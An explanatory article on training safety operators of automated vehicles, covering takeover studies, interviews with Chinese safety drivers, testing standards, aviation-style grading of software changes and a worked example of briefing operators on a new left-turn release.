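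Repetition alone also changes behaviour, partly for the worse. In an earlier study at the University of Nottingham, Burnett and colleagues (2019) had people commute in a simulated Level 3 car for a week. At first, participants steered unsteadily and varied their speed for several seconds after each takeover, but their control improved over the week without any lessons. However, they also stayed with their other tasks for longer each day and put less effort into working out what was happening around them, although the researchers had told them what to do. People can therefore learn to skip the checks when they repeatedly take over and nothing goes wrong. Operators make many such routine takeovers, for example at the end of a test route.

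### A routine for looking

In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, the Nottingham researchers Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) responded to this problem with a checklist called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". Drivers first check themselves, the hazards, all the mirrors and the blind spot. They then assess their position, the road, the situation and their next step before taking the controls.

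The trial had 24 drivers. Some learned CHAT and the duties of a Level 3 driver from a narrated, interactive presentation, while the rest read a user manual based on one for a car already on sale. All of them then rode in a simulated automated car for ten minutes, were free to do other things, and got 60 seconds' notice before they had to drive.

| Average per driver | CHAT | User manual |
|---|---|---|
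| Mirror checks, from the automated drive to manual driving | 47 | 16.8 |
| Time from the notice to the first look at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Time from the notice to stopping the other task | 9.1 s | 32.5 s |
| Time spent preparing to change lanes | 4.3 s | 2.3 s |

The course told drivers to check their mirrors, so the first row mostly shows that they followed this instruction. A better test is whether drivers noticed the car tailgating them during the handover, a hazard they had to find for themselves. Ten of the 11 CHAT drivers noticed it, compared with three of those who had read the manual, which is a large effect for such a small trial. The CHAT drivers did not control the car measurably better afterwards, and they felt more pressed for time.

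CHAT suits a planned handover much better than an emergency. Even the trained drivers took 7.3 seconds to look up, more than twice the time available in the stopped-car example. An operator who worked through the list before braking would probably hit the car. Operators could use most of the list while the automation is still driving, so they already know whether the next lane is empty when something goes wrong.

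Training can also reduce long glances away from the road. Wang and colleagues cite a field study of FOCAL, an attention course for new drivers. Drivers who took it still looked inside the car for 2.5 seconds or longer in 41.9% of the situations studied, compared with 60.2% for drivers who had taken a placebo course. The placebo course rules out the possibility that any course would have made people more careful.

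### Trust and responsibility

Wang and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and found no significant difference between their three groups. They suggest that the better takeovers came more from procedural skill than from a change in trust. Procedural skill may explain the better steering, but it can't explain the faster response, because drivers who had never practised the procedure responded just as fast. With 16 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference in trust, roughly one standard deviation.

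A sense of responsibility may better explain the faster takeovers than reduced trust does. Both of the faster groups had studied their legal duties and what they had to do when using the car. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez in which drivers took over sooner after training about their own role than after training about the system's limitations. People can feel more responsible for the outcome without trusting the car any less, so this change would not show up in a trust questionnaire.

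The CHAT trial suggests that training can at least slow the growth of trust. After ten minutes of faultless automated driving, the drivers who had read the manual trusted the car more than before, while the CHAT group's ratings had not changed. This matters because only drivers with high trust crashed in the Swedish test-track study.

Ten minutes is very short compared with the hundreds of hours an operator spends watching the software drive well. Safe-D's *Driver Training for Automated Vehicle Technology* reports that drivers' behaviour and attitudes changed with time and experience of the automation, while their knowledge of it stayed the same. A written test would not detect this change, because an operator could answer every question about the software's weaknesses correctly and still have stopped watching for them.

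### How to examine drivers of automated cars

Driving examiners need to decide what a competent user of automation does. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put this question to eight assessors from the CBR, the Dutch licensing authority, who also train new examiners. ALKS is a Level 3 feature that drives in traffic jams, among other conditions.

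The researchers had the assessors use such a system on real Dutch roads instead of interviewing them. Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the view ahead, while a professional driver hidden behind a partition drove the car. An experimenter triggered takeover requests, some at random. The assessors thought aloud throughout, and the researchers used a large language model to sort the transcripts into themes.

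Five requirements emerged for drivers: look around immediately when control changes, understand why the car is behaving as it is, step in early to keep traffic flowing, keep supervising while the automation drives, and stay physically ready and aware of the current mode. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that an exam should judge how well candidates manage the system and anticipate conflicts, as well as how they react to a takeover request.

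The assessors knew that they could take their eyes off the road, but generally kept watching it. Examiners can learn from this how a conscientious driver behaves, but it is weak evidence of what ordinary drivers will do, because the drives were short and the assessors had to talk about the traffic, which made it hard to ignore. The dummy wheel did not steer the car, so the study can't provide a standard for driving after a takeover.

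The five requirements are close to a job description for a safety operator. An employer could test most of them in an afternoon, but would have to check supervision by observing ordinary shifts, because almost anyone can watch the road with an examiner sitting beside them.

Private drivers rarely face a test of this kind. Wang and colleagues write that there are no widely agreed standards for training people to use automation, although China issued guidelines in 2025 that require carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. It is uncertain whether drivers would use the training, so the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) ran an on-road experiment to find out. Employers of safety operators can avoid that problem by making training a condition of the job.

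### Silent failures late in a shift

None of the four main trials reproduced an operator's hardest task, which is to catch a failure that comes without warning, after hours of uneventful driving and perhaps months after the last training session.

| Trial | What told drivers to take over | What they were doing until then | When the test took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing, they had to recognise the conditions | Watching the system, with instructions to switch it off at its limits | Soon after training |
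| Wang and colleagues | A voice, 6 or 10 s ahead | Sums or a memory task | Immediately after training |
| Shaw and colleagues | A notice, 60 s ahead | Whatever they liked | Soon after training |
| Yao | A beep | Playing Tetris | On the last day of training and a week later |

The drivers in the first row had the least encouraging result and the job most like an operator's, since nothing prompted them. But each of their drives in the first experiment lasted at most two minutes, and they knew that any of them might contain a limit to spot.

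The trials show that training can help ordinary drivers who get a warning look back at the road sooner and take over faster. Some of this plausibly carries over to operators. Steering smoothly around an obstacle takes the same skill with or without a warning, and an operator who checks the mirrors often will know sooner whether it is safe to swerve. The trials did not test whether training helps people notice a failure that triggers no warning or stop waiting for the car to act, at the start of a shift or six hours into it.

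Sceptics can argue that no training will help much late in a shift. Training mostly adds knowledge and motivation, and Bainbridge thought monitoring wore down even highly motivated people. Teaching operators about fatigue, as Waymo does, may help them to ask for a break, but it doesn't make monitoring any easier.

Practice might slow the decline in attention if it makes the work less demanding, as it apparently did for the KAP drivers. But easier work would help only if attention fades from overload, and could speed the decline if it fades from underload.

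Practising surprise failures might change what drivers expect the car to do. In the Swedish study, the 28% of drivers who crashed had apparently expected the car to act, while drivers who were unsure avoided the crash. Drivers who have felt a car fail to brake, on a closed course or in a good simulator, might have the same useful doubt. Experienced airline pilots also had trouble with situations they never met in normal flying, which is a reason to stage such situations in training.

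Both arguments can be right. The share of failures that an operator catches is

share noticed × share of those acted on in time

Suppose an operator notices 90% of failures early in a shift and 70% late in it, and acts in time on 72% of those noticed, as in the Swedish study. The operator then catches 65% of failures early and 50% late. If practice raised the 72% to 95%, the operator would catch 86% early and 67% late. Attention would still fall by the same amount, but the practised operator would do about as well at the end of the shift as the unpractised one did at the start. Only the 72% comes from an experiment. The 90% and 70% are assumed, and the 95% is a hoped-for effect of practice.

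Practice also has limits. Zhang and colleagues found inconclusive evidence that lessons in a real car help most in situations like those in the lesson, and a software failure on the road may resemble nothing in the course. Operators also expect failures during a training session. Staging several failures a month would keep the right response fresh, but might not make operators expect one during routine driving. Staging failures on public roads would put other people at risk.

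A trial could settle much of this, but it would have to be large. A failure can truly surprise each participant only once, so each person provides a single result, a crash or no crash. If 28% of unpractised drivers crash and practice halves that share, researchers need about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four main training experiments had between 24 and 60 participants each, and none had participants monitor a self-driving car for half a shift before the test.

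## Training operators when the software changes

In the main training experiments, the car in the test worked like the one drivers had learned about. But a safety operator's car keeps changing because developers are testing its software to improve it. An operator may spend months learning how one release drives and then start a shift with another.

### How a release can make a good operator worse

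Experienced operators learn where the car tends to go wrong. They get ready before it reaches such a place and relax a little where it has always driven well. This helps them catch more failures with less effort, as long as the car keeps failing in the same places.

Suppose an experienced operator catches 95% of failures where they expect trouble and 70% elsewhere, while a newcomer with no expectations catches 80% everywhere. A new release then fixes most of the failures at roadworks but adds some at motorway merges. These figures are invented.

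| Over the same distance | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at roadworks | 8 | 1 |
| Failures at merges | 2 | 6 |
| Missed by the newcomer | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Missed by an operator who expects trouble at roadworks | 1.0 | 1.85 |
| Missed by an operator who expects trouble at merges | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The new software fails 7 times instead of 10, but the experienced operator misses nearly twice as many failures as before and now does worse than the newcomer. An experienced operator who knew about the change would miss only 0.6. The misses increase because the failures now happen in different situations. If the release had fixed the roadworks failures and left merges unchanged, the same operator would have missed only 0.65.

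A software release can also make an operator's timing wrong without adding any failures. If engineers let the car brake later, an operator who expects it to brake at the old point will take over needlessly. After a few unnecessary takeovers, the operator learns to wait. In the earlier example of a stopped car, waiting for the later braking point nearly halved the time left to act.

### Twenty-six safety drivers in China

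In *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) asked 26 safety drivers in China how they learn what their cars can do. Two of the researchers first watched safety drivers at work. The team then interviewed each of the 26 online for about an hour, between March and July 2022, and sorted the transcripts into themes. The drivers had worked for eight companies and had done the job for six months to five and a half years. All had supervised Level 3 or Level 4 cars, and nine had since left their jobs.

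The drivers' initial training was fairly thorough, lasting from a few weeks to several months. It covered the controls, the rules of conduct and what to do after an accident. Recruits then supervised the car with a coach or senior driver beside them, first on a proving ground and later on city streets. One driver said that about half of their group failed the exams. Most companies taught little about how the software worked. One driver said this was because the company thought it wasn't worth the effort.

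Once drivers were past the novice stage, their employers paid much less attention to whether they still understood the car. Drivers had to form a new mental model after every software or hardware update, and had no "standard answer" to check it against. One driver said engineers usually gave only a rough idea of a new version and did not know when it might malfunction. Another described a version with many strange problems that the engineers couldn't explain.

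Drivers worked out the new limits by trial and error on public roads, and many thought this taught them more than lessons did. One had learned from the company that the radar often misses low objects, but found the information hard to use when an obstacle suddenly appeared. The driver said that after a fright, you remember the lesson and handle it better next time. This fits the training trials in which knowing more about a system's limits did not lead to better decisions. But learning this way also puts other road users at risk, and other drivers don't learn from one driver's fright unless somebody tells them about it. It is also slow. One driver took about a year to get to know the car, and a developer may well release new software more often than that.

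Employers also gave conflicting instructions about when to intervene. One driver's company wanted its drivers to be "less sensitive", because engineers can't see how the car would have reacted if the driver takes over at the first sign of trouble. Another driver's manager told the team to take over promptly and never to test the car's limits. Eleven of the 26 had worked for more than one company, so some may have had to unlearn one rule and adopt another.

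Chu and colleagues found that drivers mostly followed these instructions when the risk was low. In an emergency they acted on instinct, and 21 of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car might be making the right decision. An instruction to wait can still do harm, because it affects how far a situation develops before it feels like an emergency to the driver.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited a small sample, partly through personal contacts, and the drivers were describing the software and management of 2022. The drivers also had reasons to be discreet. Nearly all said that supervising took more attention than driving, and few admitted that their attention ever faded, which is hard to reconcile with the vigilance experiments. Their stints were usually under an hour and on busy city streets, which may explain part of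 the difference, but Chu and colleagues also accept that drivers may not have wanted to admit to lapses. Drivers had less reason to report falsely that release notes were vague, although they may have remembered the worst ones best.

### When "fixed" needs proof

One safety driver almost hit an obstacle after a remote engineer said the car had been repaired and asked for a test, but the problem was still there. Another driver had reported a fault at the same intersection several times, and it recurred whenever the car approached.

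Waymo had a similar problem on a larger scale. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of these violations, it said, came after the company said it had updated the software to deal with the problem. Waymo announced a software recall in December, and the district reported more violations after that.

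The update may have helped, but nobody could tell from the violations alone without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. It had not fixed the problem, though, and only a count of later encounters could reveal this. Suppose a car wrongly passes one in every 100 stopped buses it meets. If an update changed nothing, the car would still have a 37% chance of getting through the next 100 encounters without a violation. Over 300 encounters, that chance would fall to about 5%.

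These cars had nobody in the driver's seat, so operator training was not a factor. If operators had been on board, announcing a fix could have been dangerous, because an operator who had learned to cover the brake near school buses would have had a reason to stop. Operators should keep an old precaution until there is evidence that the fault is gone, and they should be told what that evidence is.

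### What the standards and rules ask for

California's testing rules legally require the manufacturer to certify that each test driver has completed its training programme. Earlier versions also specified some of the training content, including the automation's limits and practice at recovering from hazardous situations. A certificate of completion doesn't by itself show that the driver knows the current software release.

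The other main documents are guidance. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (J3018, 2020), which deals with prototype vehicles, covers the training of in-vehicle test drivers for Levels 3 to 5. Britain has *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (PAS 1884), a free guide from BSI, the national standards body, and the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* for trials on public roads.

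| Document | What it asks of training | Retraining after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium | Classroom, closed course, then supervised public driving, with tests | Briefings on updates, tests on the current version, refresher courses |
| SAE International, J3018 | Training for in-vehicle test drivers | Probably similar, since the 2020 edition took in the consortium's advice |
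| BSI, PAS 1884 | Expected and unexpected behaviour, hazards, handover points, when to abort a test | Refresher training and skills tests; BSI's summary doesn't mention updates |
| Department for Transport, 2023 text | Capabilities and limits, hazardous situations, how control passes between car and driver | "Continuous development and training", with no explicit duty to retrain after an update |

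None of the four is as binding as California's rules. BSI says its guide is not an accreditation or certification system. The British code carries more weight, because ignoring it may count against a company in court. The code appears on the Department for Transport's page *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). According to a tracker of changes to that page, the department revised the guidance in June 2026, partly to simplify and clarify what it requires of safety drivers.

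The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which gives the most detailed advice on updates, says the support team should confirm before a trip that new software has passed its tests. These include regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The team should then list the significant changes, how they affect the way the car functions, and its known limits. Managers should go through this list with the crew at least daily, covering everything that has changed since that crew's last test. The process restarts if the crew, the vehicle or the trip changes.

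Operators should also take periodic written tests on the current hardware and software, and the company should update its training to match what the car now does. The closed-course training includes fault injection, in which instructors put the system into a state it can't handle so that the operator has to intervene. The consortium wants this repeated in refresher courses, because operators rarely use the skill on the road, and says nobody should ever inject faults on public roads.

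The British code sets stricter requirements for the software than for the operator supervising it. Every version should be tested extensively before it is used on a public road, typically on the bench and in simulation and then on a closed track. The company should record which version each vehicle is running, and the vehicle's data recorder should log the version along with any intervention. With those records, a company could check whether operators intervene more often, or later, in the weeks after a release.

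TRL's *SMLL Abridged Safety Case for automated public road trials London* describes a shuttle-like service with a safety driver and a software engineer on board, where any update to the driving system had to go through a change-control process. A newer British standard, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), calls for assurance that the operator's override is reliable in an emergency. A software release that changes how the override works would presumably need that assurance again.

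The guidance as a whole is much better than what the Chinese drivers described. The consortium advises briefing operators on every significant update, but it doesn't say how large a change must be before they also need practice.

### How aviation grades a change

Airlines face a similar question when pilots move to a new variant of an aircraft they already fly. These pilots take differences training, which covers only what has changed. The US Federal Aviation Administration grades this training from A to E according to how much the differences affect what a pilot has to know and do. The last column is a possible version for safety operators and does not come from any standard.

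| Grade | Pilots | Safety operators |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read a handout or bulletin | Read a note about a change that doesn't affect driving or takeovers |
| B | Take a lesson, for example on a computer | Watch a briefing with video, when the car drives differently within its old limits |
| C | Practise on a device that reproduces one system | Practise in a parked car, when a display, alert or button has changed |
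| D | Practise manoeuvres in a training device | Practise in a simulator, when the car may fail somewhere new |
| E | Train in a full flight simulator or the aircraft | Practise on a closed course, when a takeover needs different handling |

The scheme has failed badly at least once. The FAA accepted grade B for pilots moving from the previous Boeing 737 to the 737 MAX, and their course did not cover new software that could push the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and the FAA later required simulator training. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the grade low, because airlines prefer not to take pilots off the schedule for training. A robotaxi developer has a similar reason, because operators training on a test track are not collecting miles. The developer should therefore have each release graded by someone whose deadline doesn't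 depend on it.

Aviation also has an easier task. New aircraft variants arrive years apart, and their makers can usually specify how each system will behave, whereas a driving software release may come within weeks of the last, and its engineers may not know where it will fail. An operator's employer would have to grade each release by what it might have changed unintentionally as well as by what it was meant to change. For instance, if engineers retrain the software that predicts what other road users will do, a grade lower than D is hard to justify, even if the intended improvement is small.

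### What to teach after a release

The evidence supports eight items, some much better than others. In this table, "standard" means one of the guidance documents calls for the item, and "study" means research on drivers supports it. "Inferred" means the item follows from other findings, but no study cited here has tested it.

| Item | Basis |
|---|---|
| What changed | Standard |
| Where the car may now fail | Standard |
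| Old faults not confirmed as fixed | Standard for faults known to remain; inferred for announced fixes |
| Changed controls or alerts | Standard for knowing how control passes; inferred for practising after each change |
| When to intervene | Standard for having abort criteria; inferred for revising them with each release |
| Practice on a track or simulator | Standard for first and refresher training; study for better handling; inferred after an update |
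| A check before driving in public | Standard for periodic tests; inferred for each major release |
| A way to report surprises | Standard; the interviews show why it is needed |

A change list written for engineers doesn't help operators much, because entries such as "improved object tracking" don't tell them where to look. "May now brake late for a car that is half out of a parking space" is more useful, even if the engineers aren't certain it will happen. The briefing also has to be short. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) argues that people need an accurate picture of a new autopilot before they use it, but are unlikely to put enough time and effort into studying samples of its critical behaviour. It is probably better to show operators three clips of behaviour that is new to them than to cover everything in thirty.

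Companies that want operators to wait should say how long, and revise the limit when the car's normal behaviour changes. An operator can practise "Brake if the car has not started slowing by the second lane marking", but has to guess what "Be less sensitive" means and take the blame for guessing wrong. One of the Chinese drivers said that a driver who takes over just before a crash may be held responsible for causing it, while one who doesn't take over has neglected their duty.

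Operators need to practice with changed controls because people act from habit in an emergency. If a light touch on the wheel no longer switches off the automation after a software update, an operator who has read about the change may still steer lightly and assume they are in control. They would discover this mistake in ten minutes of practice in a parked car.

Operators learn about new faults faster when they share reports of surprises. Suppose a new fault appears once every 5,000 miles and each operator covers 100 miles a shift. One operator will encounter it about once in 50 shifts, but a fleet of 50 operators will encounter it about once a day. If the first report reaches the next morning's briefing, most of the fleet can learn about the fault without encountering it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends a similar practice, with a debriefing after each trip and new limits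 added to the list for later shifts.

Operators have to be willing to report problems, though. One driver interviewed by Chu and colleagues kept guesses about faults private until completely certain, for fear of being wrong in front of engineers. Another avoided asking a manager simple questions so as not to look incompetent. Eight drivers said their companies punished or even dismissed drivers over accidents. At such a company, an operator who nearly missed a takeover has the strongest reason to keep quiet, even though that report would be the most useful. Drivers also said they felt satisfied when a fault they had reported was fixed, and neglected when they heard nothing back. Telling them what happened to their reports takes little effort.

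### A hypothetical release: unprotected left turns

In the United States, an unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Suppose a robotaxi used to wait for a gap of at least 7 seconds before making this turn, which annoyed the drivers behind it. A new software release accepts a gap of 5.5 seconds. The car takes 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane, so the minimum margin has fallen from 3 seconds to 1.5.

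The change list gives the old and new gaps in both seconds and metres. An oncoming car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) is 140 metres away at the old gap of 7 seconds and 110 metres away at the new gap of 5.5. Without this information, an experienced operator would see the automated car pull out in front of traffic it had always waited for, and couldn't tell whether this was a fault or the new normal behaviour. The list also includes a fault from the previous release, which sometimes began a turn and then stopped for a pedestrian on the far side, leaving the car across the oncoming lane. Engineers believe they have fixed this, but the list marks it "fix not confirmed" because the fault matters more now that a 1.5-second pause uses up the whole margin.

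At the briefing, operators watch video of one turn at the old gap, one at the new gap, and one in which the old fault occurs. They are also told to brake if the car starts to go when the gap looks shorter than the one in the video, but only before it enters the oncoming lane. Braking later could leave the car stopped in the path of oncoming traffic, so they should normally accelerate and finish the turn themselves if the way ahead is clear. If a pedestrian is in the way, they have to stop even in the oncoming lane, so they should check the far crosswalk before the car moves.

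Operators have little time to apply the rule. At 5 metres per second (11 mph), an operator who takes a second to respond travels 5 metres, and then needs another 1.8 metres to stop if the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The operator therefore has to decide almost 7 metres before the oncoming lane. At many junctions this means judging the gap, with a foot over the brake, while the car is still waiting.

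This release changes both where the car may fail and how to take over, so it gets grade E. Each operator supervises 20 turns on a closed course, with a remotely controlled soft dummy as the oncoming car. In ten randomly chosen turns, the instructor makes the automation accept too short a gap or stop halfway.

The operator passes by handling at least nine of the ten faults correctly. An operator who would catch 95% of such faults has a 91% chance of passing, while one who would catch only 70% has a 15% chance. If the check used only three faults and required the operator to handle all of them, the weaker operator would pass about one time in three. The check can't show how the operator will do when not expecting a fault, so passing it is only a minimum requirement.

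For the first two weeks, a second operator sits in the passenger seat, as one did at Uber until a few months before the Tempe crash. The second operator watches the far crosswalk, calls out pedestrians and records each gap, so the operator behind the wheel can keep watching the oncoming traffic. The company also limits the release to junctions where oncoming traffic travels at 35 mph or less.

Two people then have to sign off. The head of testing confirms that the old fault has not recurred in 300 simulated turns of the kind that triggered it, and that the closed-course runs match the simulation. The head of training confirms that every operator on the roster has passed, and reads the reports from the first two weeks. If several operators have braked for gaps within the software's normal range, they may have misunderstood the briefing, or they may have noticed that 5.5 seconds is too short.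 The company should look at the recordings before telling them to wait longer.

All this would take perhaps a day per operator, and the company would also have to pay a second salary for two weeks. That would be excessive for a change to the colour of a map display, which is the reason for grading releases.

### Testing whether it works

The four main training trials can't show whether a course on software changes works, because the software in them didn't change after people had learned it. It is unclear whether anyone has run a trial with safety operators in which it did. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* covers a related problem, preparing people for an unfamiliar autopilot. But people meeting their first autopilot don't have the old habits that a safety operator must unlearn.

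A useful trial would first let people supervise one release for long enough to learn its weaknesses. The researchers would then switch them to a second release that fixes one weakness and introduces another. One group would get a short release note, another a full briefing, and a third the briefing plus practice. The researchers would mainly measure how many people caught the new failure the first time it happened. They should also count needless takeovers where the old weakness used to be, because a course that only made people nervous would also lead them to catch more failures.

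A developer with a large fleet could test, without a laboratory, whether adding practice to a briefing prepares operators better than the briefing alone. It could randomly assign operators to one or the other, then test them all on a closed course, keeping everyone on the old release in public until the tests were finished. Operators who did badly could then practise until they passed, so the comparison would not put an unprepared operator on the road.
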